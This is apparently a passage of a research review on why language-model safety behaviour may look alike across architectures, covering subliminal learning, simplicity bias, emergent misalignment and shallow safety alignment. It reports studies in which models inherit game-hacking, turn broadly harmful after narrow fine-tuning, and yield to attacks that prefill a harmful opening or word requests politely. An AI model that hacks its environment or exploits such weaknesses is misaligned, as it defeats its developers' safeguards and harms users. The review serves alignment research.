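Most of the change came during training on example conversations. Some of it was just the model learning to answer questions, but the base model already tended to favour the same answers. When Parikh compared the probabilities of the panel's top few answers in each category, the base model ranked the panel's favourite first in 68% of categories, against 17% by chance, and the figure was still 68% after training on conversations. Fine-tuning mostly made the model more likely to give the answers it already favoured. Refusal may develop similarly, with pretraining teaching the model to recognise harm and a fairly small set of examples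 making it refuse consistently.

By contrast, the base model never gave "serendipity" in 199 valid answers, but after training on conversations the word became the most common answer, at 14%. It appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million training examples, and in some of those it is the output of a made-up tool for generating random words. Parikh did not test whether these examples caused the change. If they did, a few hundred examples would be enough to give a model a preference that looks like a general property of language models.

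Parikh also found that models from the same family shared particular rare answers more often than their general tendency to give unusual answers would predict. For 56 of 93 models, the most similar model was from the same family, compared with about 43 expected by chance. But none of the 5,460 pairs stood out, so the method can't identify which model learned from which.

The study shows that separately developed models can agree closely when nothing in the task requires it. Similar refusals are therefore weaker evidence of a shared understanding of danger, since the models could instead have adopted a conventional answer. We cannot tell from the study how much of the agreement comes from shared training data, because the models also have similar training objectives. Parikh also did not sort the models by architecture or ask them about anything harmful.

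### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data that seem unrelated to it. In their main experiment, they prompted a teacher to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, removed anything that referred to owls, and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student came to prefer owls too. This worked when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model.

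The effect extends to behaviour that matters for safety. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, steered a Qwen model to cheat in a chess environment where it could win only by hacking the game. They then trained copies of the original model to match the steered model's probabilities on number sequences. The copies tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for copies trained on numbers from teachers that had not been steered to cheat. Askin (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, also found that students inherit misalignment through seemingly harmless data. The choice of data changed how much misalignment a student inherited from the same teacher. The teacher determined the subjects and tasks in which the misalignment was strongest.

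Subliminal learning is a useful test of the shared-data explanation because researchers can train different networks on identical data and see whether they learn the same thing.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved that, near a common starting point, a student that imitates a teacher's outputs cannot move against the direction the teacher moved. The derivation below follows *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), which restates the result in terms of small changes.

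Let θ₀ be the teacher and student's shared starting parameters. Learning the trait changes the teacher's parameters by Δ_T. Let z be the list of a model's outputs on the student's training inputs, such as its scores for the next number. Let J be the table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes slightly from θ₀.

1. The teacher's outputs have changed by about J Δ_T.
2. The student is still at θ₀, so the gap between its outputs and the teacher's is also about J Δ_T.
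3. The student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared gap. This moves it by Δ_S ≈ η JᵀJ Δ_T.
4. The inner product of the two movements is therefore Δ_T · Δ_S ≈ η ‖J Δ_T‖².

A squared length is never negative, so the student moves either partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it. The inner product is zero only if the teacher's change has no first-order effect on the outputs that the student imitates. If the teacher took a gradient step on some loss, the student's step also reduces that loss or leaves it unchanged, to first order, even if the loss concerns owls and the student has seen only numbers.

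For example, suppose a model has two parameters, a and b. Its output on number prompts is a + 2b, and its preference for owls is a. Training the teacher to prefer owls moves its parameters by (1, 0), which raises its number output by 1. With η = 0.1, the student's parameters move by 0.1 × (1, 2) × 1 = (0.1, 0.2). The inner product of the two moves is 0.1, and the student's preference for owls rises by 0.1.

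Another student might have the same number output, a + 2b, but a preference for owls of −a. Imitating the same numbers also moves this student's parameters by (0.1, 0.2), but its preference for owls falls by 0.1 because its parameters connect the numbers to owls differently.

A transformer and a Mamba model don't have the same parameters at all, so the inner product between their movements is undefined. We can still write down the student's step:

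Δ_S ≈ η J_Sᵀ (z_T − z_S + J_T Δ_T)

where z_T and z_S are the two models' outputs before the teacher acquired the trait, and J_T and J_S are their separate tables. With a shared start, z_T and z_S cancel out and the two tables are the same. Without one, the student also has to learn every other difference between itself and the teacher, and nothing ensures that J_Sᵀ J_T Δ_T will move it towards the trait.

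Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) reached the same result in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* by tracking changes in outputs instead of parameters. Let the matrix M describe how training on the unrelated outputs affects the outputs that express the trait. If the teacher and student start from the same parameters, the change in the teacher's trait carries over to the student through the product M Mᵀ, which can never reverse it overall. If they have different architectures, the product would be M_S M_Tᵀ, with separate matrices for student and teacher, and it could either pass on the change or reverse it. It would help the student learn the trait if both networks connected numbers and owls in similar ways, but the shared-data explanation was supposed to work without that kind of internal similarity.

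Other accounts of the effect also require an extra condition when the teacher and student models differ. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) treats the student's ability to recognise the teacher's signal as a separate requirement to test experimentally. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must share the structures that link a bias to its effect on outputs.

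The theorem guarantees only the first small step. Zhang and Chen found that students learned more as the teacher moved away from the starting point, then less once it had moved too far. They also found that architecture affects how much students learn, even with a shared starting point. They trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes, then trained each student only to imitate its teacher's outputs on pictures of digits. Students with a small perceptron network made this mistake about 41% as often as their teachers, those with simulated quantum networks 95% as often, and those with convolutional networks (a standard design for images) almost never.

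### Transfer between different models

The theorem shows that shared initial weights are enough for some transfer, but not that they are necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied whether teacher and student shared initial weights, pretraining text, the order of that text, size and architecture. They used small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families, mostly with 160 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained each teacher to favour an animal, then trained a student on number sequences the teacher wrote. They trained a matched control student on numbers written by a model without the preference.

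Transfer between different models is weak and depends on the training settings, so the researchers counted exceedances, which are students of a biased teacher that give the target animal a higher probability than any of the controls does. If the controls' probabilities ranged from 1% to 4%, a student at 5% would be an exceedance, but one at 3% would not. The size of the effect is the student's probability minus that of its own matched control, so if that control was at 2%, the effect for the student at 5% would be 3 percentage points.

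| Teacher and student | Runs that were exceedances | Median gain among exceedances (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

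Some transfer occurred in every condition. There were 774 exceedances between architectures, while more than 229 would occur by chance only 5% of the time. OLMo models that differed in both initial weights and pretraining text also passed on preferences, with a median gain of 2.5 points, compared with 9.6 when teacher and student were the same model. Transfer therefore doesn't strictly require a shared starting point.

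But the medians cover only the successful runs. In 86% of the runs between architectures, the student did not beat every control, so the typical effect was smaller than 2.5 points. Pythia and OLMo are also both transformers, so moving between them is a much smaller change than replacing attention with a state-space update. The traits tested were mostly preferences for animals, with a few tests on trees and colours. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training had damaged the student's general language ability. These results do not show that a tendency to refuse would pass between architectures through unrelated data.

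Tang and colleagues got more consistent transfer when the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. However, those probabilities included the one for "bear", even when the word never appeared in the text. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely words, almost nothing passed from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million once the researchers removed animal names from the comparison. Much of the transfer between these models therefore seems to have depended on words whose meaning they shared.

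Larger models that had been trained to follow instructions showed almost no subliminal transfer to different models. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trained student models on numbers generated by a version of Qwen2.5-7B that favoured cats. Students built on the same model named cats as their favourite in 67.7% of answers, up from 2.0%. In four other sizes of Qwen2.5, the change was between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. Transfer between Qwen and OLMo also failed in both directions, and most students stayed at or below their original rates. Dubiński and colleagues tried to transfer letter-counting skill from a Qwen model to Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano. The student scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control, although it reached 80.9% when trained on the task directly.

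Blank and colleagues explain this by treating the trait as a vector that the prompt adds to the teacher's activations. Some of the vector's effects depend on its meaning, such as more talk of cats, and others are peculiar to the model, such as a slight preference for certain numbers. Filtering removes the first kind from the data. A copy of the teacher can still recover the vector from the second kind, but a different model associates those numbers with something else or with nothing. To test this, they added a model's own trait vector to it, which made it better at predicting numbers that the same model had written with the same trait. OLMo's vectors, however, made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

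These results are compatible with the small effects that Tang and colleagues found, some of which could come from simple statistics that any model can learn. When they kept only how often the teacher used each number and discarded the order, Pythia students still acquired 40–92% of the preference from a teacher of the same model, and OLMo students 5–36%. Together, the experiments suggest that hidden signals pass strongly between copies of a model and weakly, if at all, between different models. Such signals probably don't explain why refusal appears in so many architectures, unless the models descend from the same weights.

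### What shared data can explain

Shared data can explain similar behaviour when the text itself shows the behaviour to be learned. Any model that has learned the language can learn from example refusals, whether it is a transformer or a state-space model. Shared data also accounts for some facts that are hard to explain in other ways. If developers use similar examples, their models will have similar gaps, such as the weakness to attackers who supply the opening words of an answer. And if safety depends on the examples, models with the same architecture can differ greatly in safety, as the two versions of Llama did.

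But a dataset doesn't determine what a network learns from it. Suppose that every harmful request in a safety dataset is a blunt command and every harmless one is a polite question. One model could learn to refuse dangerous requests and another to refuse blunt ones, and both would fit the data perfectly. They would differ only on kinds of requests missing from the dataset, such as a polite request for bomb-making instructions or a blunt request for a cake recipe. If networks with different architectures agree on those cases, something besides the data must lead them to the same rule, perhaps a shared bias towards simple solutions.

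Number sequences show that the same kind of data can affect models differently. Numbers from a Qwen teacher gave a copy of Qwen a strong preference for cats, but an OLMo student trained on such numbers named cats 1.7% of the time, barely more than its original 1.5%. If refusals are different because their meaning is plain, we still need to explain why such different networks understand the text in similar ways.

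Shared data is also a weak explanation for similar internal representations. The bird experiment by Nielsen and colleagues showed that a student can match its teacher's accuracy without keeping the information a linear probe could read from the teacher. Likewise, shared training data could make a transformer and Falcon-Mamba refuse the same requests without making it possible to transfer a harm detector between them by rotation.

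A direct test would be to train a transformer and a state-space model on pretraining texts that don't overlap and include nothing written by AI, with different people writing each model's safety examples. If the two models still agreed on unfamiliar borderline requests, overlap in their data could not be the reason, though both sets of writers might have had the same idea of harm. If they disagreed much more than two models trained on the same material, shared data would explain much of why alignment seems not to depend on architecture. Comparing existing models can't easily settle this, because models trained on one another's outputs don't provide independent evidence.

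## A shared preference for simple solutions

A shared preference for simple solutions might determine what networks learn from a safety dataset if the dataset itself doesn't. It could lead both a transformer and a Mamba model to learn a general rule for refusing instead of memorising the requests in the dataset. This preference is real, but different architectures trained on identical data often learn different solutions, and the simplest one isn't always safe.

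### Many solutions fit the same data

Training is underspecified when several solutions fit the training data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes ordinary testing a weak guarantee of safety.

An artificial language illustrates the problem. Every string consists of some a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aabb, so the counts are always equal and the a's always come first. A string that starts with bbaab already breaks the ordering rule, but adding one more a would still make the counts equal. The training data contain no such strings, so they don't determine how a model should continue it.

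*Position* (2024), a paper on what language models learn beyond good prediction, reports that transformers kept the numbers equal in 43.7% of such cases, averaged over 20 random seeds (which set a network's starting weights). The researchers also trained one model with an extra loss term that encouraged following the rule and another with a term that discouraged it. All the models reached the same test loss but differed widely in how often they followed the rule, so test loss can't account for the 43.7%. The researchers attribute it to inductive bias, a learning system's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well.

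Safety training leaves a similar choice open. A model could refuse dangerous requests, refuse requests that contain alarming words, or memorise the harmful requests in the dataset. Memorising takes the most information to store and fails on new requests. Which of the other two is simpler depends on the concepts the model has already learned. A network trained from scratch would have to learn a concept of harm, so a list of alarming words might be simpler. If the model already learned that concept in pretraining, safety training may need to do little more than link it to refusal. The simplicity explanation therefore works best together with convergence, which would explain why each architecture learns a similar concept of harm. Simplicity would then explain why safety training uses that concept.

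### How singular learning theory weighs loss against complexity

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues make the idea precise with singular learning theory, a mathematical framework that Sumio Watanabe developed. Most of its results concern Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner does not search for a single best setting of a network's parameters. It starts by giving some weight to every setting, then multiplies each weight by the probability that the setting assigns to the training data. A solution is a region of settings around a low point of the loss, and its weight is the total over that region:

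−log Z(u) ≈ n ℓ(u) + λ(u) log n

The symbols mean the following:

- u is the setting at the low point, and Z(u) is the total weight of the region around it.
- n is the number of training examples.
- ℓ(u) is the average loss per example, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct output.
- λ(u) is the local learning coefficient, a measure of the solution's complexity. Lower means simpler.
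- log is the natural logarithm.

Subtracting one solution's total from another's gives the log odds of u over a rival v:

log [Z(u) / Z(v)] ≈ n (ℓ(v) − ℓ(u)) + (λ(v) − λ(u)) log n

A positive result favours u. The first term rewards a better fit and grows in proportion to the amount of data, while the second rewards simplicity and grows much more slowly.

For example, let u be a general rule for refusing, and let v be a more complex solution that also fits some odd cases in the dataset. The loss of u is 0.001 higher than that of v, and the dataset has n = 50,000 examples, so log n is about 10.8.

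| Complexity gap, λ(v) − λ(u) | Loss term | Complexity term | Log odds of the general rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −50 | +108 | +58 |
| 2 | −50 | +22 | −28 |

The general rule is practically certain at log odds of +58 and practically ruled out at −28. The two solutions would be equally likely at a gap of about 4.6. If the gap were 10 in a transformer and 2 in a Mamba model, the two models would learn different solutions from the same data, even though both preferred simplicity and each solution had the same loss in both models.

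The amount of data matters too. With a gap of 10, the general rule wins until there are about 117,000 examples, but with a gap of 2 it wins only until about 20,000. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, and similarly concludes that the feature a network learns depends on how much training data it has.

The gap can easily differ between architectures, because λ depends on how a network's weights produce its behaviour. λ measures how fast the region of good settings shrinks as we tolerate less extra loss. For example, two tiny networks with a single weight w might each multiply their input by a number a, where a = w in the first network and a = w³ in the second. They can compute exactly the same functions.

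If the correct value of a is 0 and the extra loss is a², the extra loss is w² in the first network and w⁶ in the second. Keeping it below one in a million requires w to be within 0.001 of zero in the first network but only within 0.1 in the second. λ is 1/2 in the first network and 1/6 in the second. If the correct value of a is 1, λ is 1/2 in both. So in the second network, ignoring the input (a = 0) is simpler than using it (a = 1), while in the first the two solutions are equally simple.

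Attention and a state-space update differ far more than w and w³ do. Simplicity can explain why alignment generalises only if the gaps between competing solutions are similar across such designs, or at least fall on the same side of the break-even point. Nothing in the formula implies that they would. Researchers can estimate λ in trained networks, so they could test this by comparing the same pair of solutions in a transformer and a state-space model.

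These results also concern Bayesian learning, and it is only a hypothesis that they apply to ordinary training. Developers train networks by gradient descent, which takes small downhill steps from one starting point and need not end where the Bayesian weight is greatest. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this but cite an encouraging experiment by Carroll and colleagues, who trained transformers to solve small regression problems given in the prompt. The networks first approached a general solution with a low estimated λ, then moved to a memorising solution with a higher one. The formula predicts this order if more training acts like more data.

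The theory is harder to apply to safety training, which starts from a pretrained model and usually changes it modestly. A simple solution could still be too far from that model for training to reach.

### Do architectures prefer the same solutions?

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of architecture from that of training by studying untrained networks with random weights. They measured the complexity of the functions these networks computed, for instance by how rapidly the output varied and how well it compressed. Small networks with ReLUs, a common activation function that sets negative values to zero, nearly always computed simple functions, however deep the network. Networks with sine or tanh activations computed much more complex functions when the networks were deep or had large weights.

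Residual connections and layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size, lowered complexity, while multiplying internal signals together raised it. An untrained transformer, GPT-2, tended to produce simple sequences, and changing its activation function changed how simple they were.

These findings suggest why very different language models might share a simplicity bias. Transformers and Mamba models both have residual connections and normalisation, which favour simple functions. Both also multiply signals, Transformers in attention and Mamba in its input-dependent state update, which favours complex functions. But the experiments didn't include Mamba or any other state-space model, so they can't show whether the net effect is the same in both architectures. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) likewise concludes that the bias depends on particular design choices,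 especially the activation function. Some apparently general properties of neural networks may therefore exist because developers keep reusing the same components.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) provides strong evidence for a shared preference among trained networks. Its datasets contained several features that each predicted the right label perfectly, one of them much simpler than the rest. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks (GRUs) all relied on the simplest feature. Scrambling that feature reduced AUROC to about 0.5, while scrambling all the complex features left it at 1.00.

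Architectures agree less when no solution is clearly the simplest. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained several architectures, including the recurrent LSTM and xLSTM, on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. They then gave the models strings that had already broken the order rule.

| Architecture | Test loss | Equal numbers, normal strings | Equal numbers, rule-breaking strings |
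|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.022 | 100% | 66% |
| xLSTM | 0.019 | 100% | 44% |
| LSTM | 0.019 | 100% | 38% |
| Mamba | 0.019 | 100% | 30% |
| Random guessing | – | 11% | 15% |

All four architectures learned the normal strings well, with nearly the same loss, but on unfamiliar strings the transformer kept the numbers equal more than twice as often as Mamba. These figures are averages over five seeds. Results varied considerably between seeds for every architecture except Mamba, so the order of the middle two means little.

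No architecture was consistently best at extending a rule. On strings of nested brackets, the transformer followed the surviving rule 98% of the time and the LSTM 54%. When the brackets had to pair up but did not have to nest, the transformer followed it 98% of the time and the LSTM 100%. Both had learned the normal strings well in each language. A small change to the rules therefore reduced the gap between them from 44 percentage points to 2.

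*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) reports a starker difference. On a synthetic comparison task, a transformer generalised to examples outside its training distribution, while a Mamba model of the same size scored near zero on them despite perfect accuracy on familiar examples. Recurrent designs have advantages on other tasks. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) found that transformers learned to track a changing state fairly efficiently at one fixed text length, but needed much more data to handle several lengths. A recurrent network applies the same update at every step, so a single rule for all lengths is plausibly a simpler solution for it than for a transformer.

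Models with the same architecture can generalise differently when trained from different random seeds. In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024), the best of five seeds did far better than the median for some transformers, and Mamba and RWKV-6 were similarly unstable. If one architecture doesn't reliably find the general solution, a preference for simplicity can't by itself ensure that two architectures will.

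Small changes to an architecture can also have large effects. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, changed only a transformer's non-linear functions, tuning them to one task before retraining the network from scratch. On tasks such as addition, the new versions learned two to three times faster in some cases, generalised better and varied less between seeds. Few of these benefits carried over to other tasks, where many of the new designs did worse than a standard transformer. On English and computer code, the gains were smaller but transferred much better between datasets. Language may therefore be less sensitive to such changes than arithmetic. However, we can't infer from better text prediction which rule a model would follow in an unfamiliar situation.

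Most of these experiments trained small networks from scratch on artificial tasks, whereas safety training starts with a model that already represents harm. If linking that representation to refusal is much simpler than any alternative, every architecture might learn to do it, just as every network in the 2020 experiments learned the simplest feature. We would then expect architectures to agree about blatant requests but not necessarily about borderline ones, where several rules of similar complexity fit the training data.

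### A simple solution can be an unsafe one

The formula has no term for safety, so a simplicity bias can favour an unsafe solution as easily as a safe one. Let u now be "refuse requests that sound alarming" and v be "refuse dangerous requests, however politely they are worded". With the same losses and a complexity gap of 10, the log odds are still +58 in favour of u, but u is now a rule that an attacker can evade by asking politely.

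Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues regard this as a serious problem for alignment. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a rough heuristic that satisfies most of the training examples may be much simpler than the behaviour the developers wanted. Even if the right behaviour fits the training data best, a learner with limited data could settle on the heuristic. The researchers also warn that compressing a finished model to run on a phone or robot could worsen the problem, since compression tends to sacrifice accuracy for simplicity.

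Teney and colleagues demonstrated this kind of shortcut in *Neural Redshift* by placing a coloured band beside images of handwritten digits. During training, both the colour and the digit predicted the correct answer. Networks with a strong simplicity bias relied on the colour, while those with a moderate bias were best at learning the digit. Blunt wording could be a similar shortcut in a safety dataset. If models with different architectures all learned it, that would help explain why they share weaknesses, such as being fooled by role-play.

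The explanation also becomes circular if we call refusal "simple" only because so many models learn it. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that we could describe almost any preference among solutions as a preference for simplicity, and that finding such a bias doesn't explain why it leads to good solutions. To avoid circularity, researchers need a measure of complexity, such as λ, that they can apply before they know which solution the models will learn.

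### Emergent misalignment as a test

In emergent misalignment, networks seem to learn a broad, harmful solution rather than a narrow one. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code and it began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, even advocating the eradication of humanity. A model trained on bad financial advice could fit the data by learning to give bad advice only about money or by learning to be harmful in general. If the general solution is simpler, the simplicity explanation predicts that models of every architecture will tend to adopt it.

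Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrower solution by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice while raising and lowering the size of the training steps on different schedules. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one run learned the financial data better than the other and also behaved better in general. On their largest sets of questions, the biggest such advantage was about 1.5 to 4 points on a 100-point scale. In most cases, the better a model fitted the financial data, the worse it behaved elsewhere.

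This fits the idea that the broad solution is easier to reach, but doesn't prove it. All the runs in this search started from the same model and used LoRA, which trains small additions to a network and leaves its original weights fixed. A narrow solution might exist that these schedules couldn't find. The researchers also didn't measure the complexity of either solution, so the broad one could be favoured for a reason other than simplicity.

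What the model learned in pretraining may be one such reason. Zhang and colleagues compared each misaligned model with its base model, question by question. On the two larger sets of questions, the two models' harmlessness scores had an average correlation of about 0.3. The activations that a question produced before the harmful fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in scores after it. So the outcome depends partly on what was already in the model, but different harmful datasets still had different effects. Most of this evidence comes from a single model family.

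*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives stronger evidence that fine-tuning uses a solution the model already has. Fine-tuning on four unrelated kinds of harmful data relied on the same small set of directions, which existed beforehand. Removing those directions from the activations throughout training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model with no harmful training raised it to as much as 45.4%. Spreading a fixed amount of harmful data over more subjects also increased broad misalignment, as expected if training favours simple solutions, because each added subject would need its own narrow rule, whereas one general rule covers them all.

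However, some of the evidence about emergent misalignment is fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. They reproduced the original effect, and at first the model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and then resist becoming misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misbehave again. They also found no internal change that reliably accompanied the misbehaviour. They conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated how robust emergent misalignment is, not that it is unreal. This matters for the simplicity explanation because the solution a model learns may depend on features of the data as superficial as length.

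A rival account doesn't assume that models learn a general rule of being harmful. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's activations to measure how far each test question was from the harmful training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, misbehaviour fell steadily with distance, with an average correlation of −0.73. They found no such consistent pattern when they told the original models to act evil. Rewriting the data from advice into code, or the reverse, without changing the content cut misalignment by 52.5% on average.

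They also found that the misbehaviour did not always have the same internal basis. In an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing a direction taken from a copy trained on insecure code increased the rate to 15.3%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that all harmful data lead to a single simple solution. The simplicity explanation could survive in a weaker form, in which models extend what they have learned smoothly to similar inputs, but this would predict safe behaviour only near the safety data.

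Activation directions transfer unevenly between model families. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested directions from Qwen, Llama, Ministral and Gemma. Directions from Gemma and Qwen could suppress misalignment in other families, but Llama's directions transferred poorly, even though directions from other families worked on Llama. If all four had learned the same solution in the same form, we would expect transfer to work about equally well both ways.

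In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 harmful datasets, using the same procedure throughout. Their score is the share of the possible increase in misbehaviour that occurred, so a rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, a hybrid with state-space layers. Ministral also lost 6.7 points of general ability, so part of its score may reflect damage to the model.

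Domingues and colleagues suggest that the hybrid's score may reflect fine-tuning having less effect on it, rather than state-space layers changing which solution a model prefers. Their LoRA set-up changed the perceptrons in all 64 layers and the attention in 16, but not the part of the other 48 that moves information between positions. Li and colleagues induced misalignment in Qwen3.5-27B, which is also a hybrid, so the design alone doesn't prevent it. A model can also resist without state-space layers, as Gemma-4-31B, a transformer, scored only 0.079. There was only one training run for each model and dataset, and transformers differed greatly from one another, so we can't tell from these scores whether the two architectures share a preference.

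## The training objective as the common cause

If different architectures aren't reliably biased towards the same solutions, their similar refusals may come from the training objective that developers hold constant. Nearly every language model learns by predicting the next token, and the simplest form of safety training applies the same objective to example refusals. The error signal from this objective depends only on a model's outputs, so a transformer and a Mamba model with the same outputs get the same signal. The signal is strongest at the start of a refusal, which could explain why safety training changes both models in similar ways and leaves them with similar weaknesses.

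### Why learning concentrates at the start

For a single token, this loss is the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct token y. The gradient shows how the loss responds to a small change in each logit z:

∂L/∂z_y = p_y − 1, and ∂L/∂z_j = p_j for every other token j

Suppose a model that doesn't yet refuse is being trained on the answer "Sorry, I can't help with that". It gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.05, so the gradient on that token's logit has a size of 0.95. Near the end of the refusal, the model may give the next word a probability of 0.98, because its pretraining data contained many refusals. The gradient there has a size of only 0.02. In both cases the size is one minus the token's probability, regardless of how the network computed that probability.

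This comparison is per token, and a long answer has many later tokens. Three hundred gradients of 0.02 add up to 6 in size, more than the first token's 0.95. But they concern different words in different contexts, so they may partly cancel out in the weight update, whereas the first token is much the same in most refusals.

### Shallow safety alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" for safety training that mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers. They compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their safety-trained versions on 330 harmful instructions. The safety-trained Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The KL divergence between the two versions' predictions on the same harmful answers was much higher for the first few tokens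 than for later ones.

When the base models had to begin their responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models could evidently already continue a refusal, so safety training could succeed on ordinary tests just by teaching them to start one.

Qi and colleagues also measured the gradients while training the safe Llama to give harmful answers. The loss and the gradients were both largest at the first few tokens, as we would expect when a model assigns the opening of an answer a low probability but predicts the rest easily.

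The loss is one cause, and the training data is another. People rarely write examples in which an assistant starts to help with a harmful request and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal rarely produces harmful openings, so it gets little training in recovering from them. When Qi and colleagues added examples that began harmfully and then turned into refusals, training changed the model's predictions further into the answer. Preference data may have a similar bias, since Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the tokens that distinguish the preferred answer often come early.

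### Three derivations

Researchers have since proposed several explanations of why training produces this pattern. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* that the training signal weakens over the course of an answer for two reasons. Later tokens depend on longer contexts, which dilutes their gradients as they pass through attention. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive gradient contributions from many terms of the loss.

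In one study, the KL divergence between the safety-trained and base versions of Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 1.8 at the start of an answer to about 0.5 later on. Most of the "base-favoured tokens", to which the base model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does, were punctuation, formatting and common words. Penalising these tokens as the model wrote cut the success rate of attacks that supply a harmful opening to the answer from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little effect on general ability.

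This suggests that the base model's remaining preferences contribute to the weakness, but not that the two proposed reasons are correct. The base model will favour some tokens more than the aligned model does whenever their probability distributions differ, so finding such tokens doesn't show that learning is incomplete. These tokens were also more common at the start of answers to harmful requests (about 45) than later (about 35), although learning is supposed to be less complete later. The dilution argument is about attention, so a state-space model would need a separate argument.

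Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a proof that doesn't depend on attention. It starts from "autoregressive consistency", a model's tendency to continue the kind of answer it has begun. Their exact assumption is that, for any small ε, there is a position after which the base model gives each next token in the training answers a probability above 1 − ε. The argument then runs as follows:

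1. When one token has nearly all the probability, small changes in the logits hardly affect the probabilities. The matrix that relates the two has a size below √(2ε).
2. Another matrix, J, relates the logits to the network's weights. Assume that its size never exceeds some constant C.
3. Changing the weights therefore changes the late probabilities at a rate of at most C√(2ε), and late tokens contribute little to the gradient of the loss.
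4. After one training step, the late probabilities have barely moved. The assumption still nearly holds, so the same argument applies to the next step.

The proof covers imitation of example answers and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. It also assumes a limit on how far the whole training run moves the weights, so it applies better to light fine-tuning than to prolonged training.

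Lyu and colleagues checked their assumption on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5. They consider this high for ordinary prose, which allows many wordings, and treat it as evidence for a weaker version of the assumption.

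When the correct token has a probability of 0.5, the gradient on its logit is still 0.5, about half its size for an opening with a probability of 0.05. When ε is 0.5, the limit √(2ε) equals 1, which every model satisfies anyway. Predictability alone therefore probably explains only part of shallow alignment.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives an explanation that works even if the later words are hard to predict. It concerns reinforcement learning in which the score depends on the harm done by the whole answer. Let h_t be the expected harm once the model has written t tokens. The contribution of position t to the gradient is

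G_t = E[ Cov(h_t, ∇ log P(y_t | earlier tokens)) ]

where the covariance is over the tokens the model might choose at that position. If the choice makes no difference to the expected harm, the covariance is zero. Young calls the point at which the harm of an answer is settled the "harm horizon" and proves that later positions contribute nothing to this gradient.

For example, suppose a model opens 80% of its answers to a harmful request with "Sure" and 20% with "Sorry". The harm is 1 if it ends up helping and 0 if it refuses. Young measures how much a token matters by the variance it adds to the expected harm:

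| Model's behaviour | First token | Tenth token |
|---|---|---|
| It always continues as it began | 0.16 | 0 |
| Half of its "Sure" answers turn into refusals at the tenth token | 0.04 | 0.20 |

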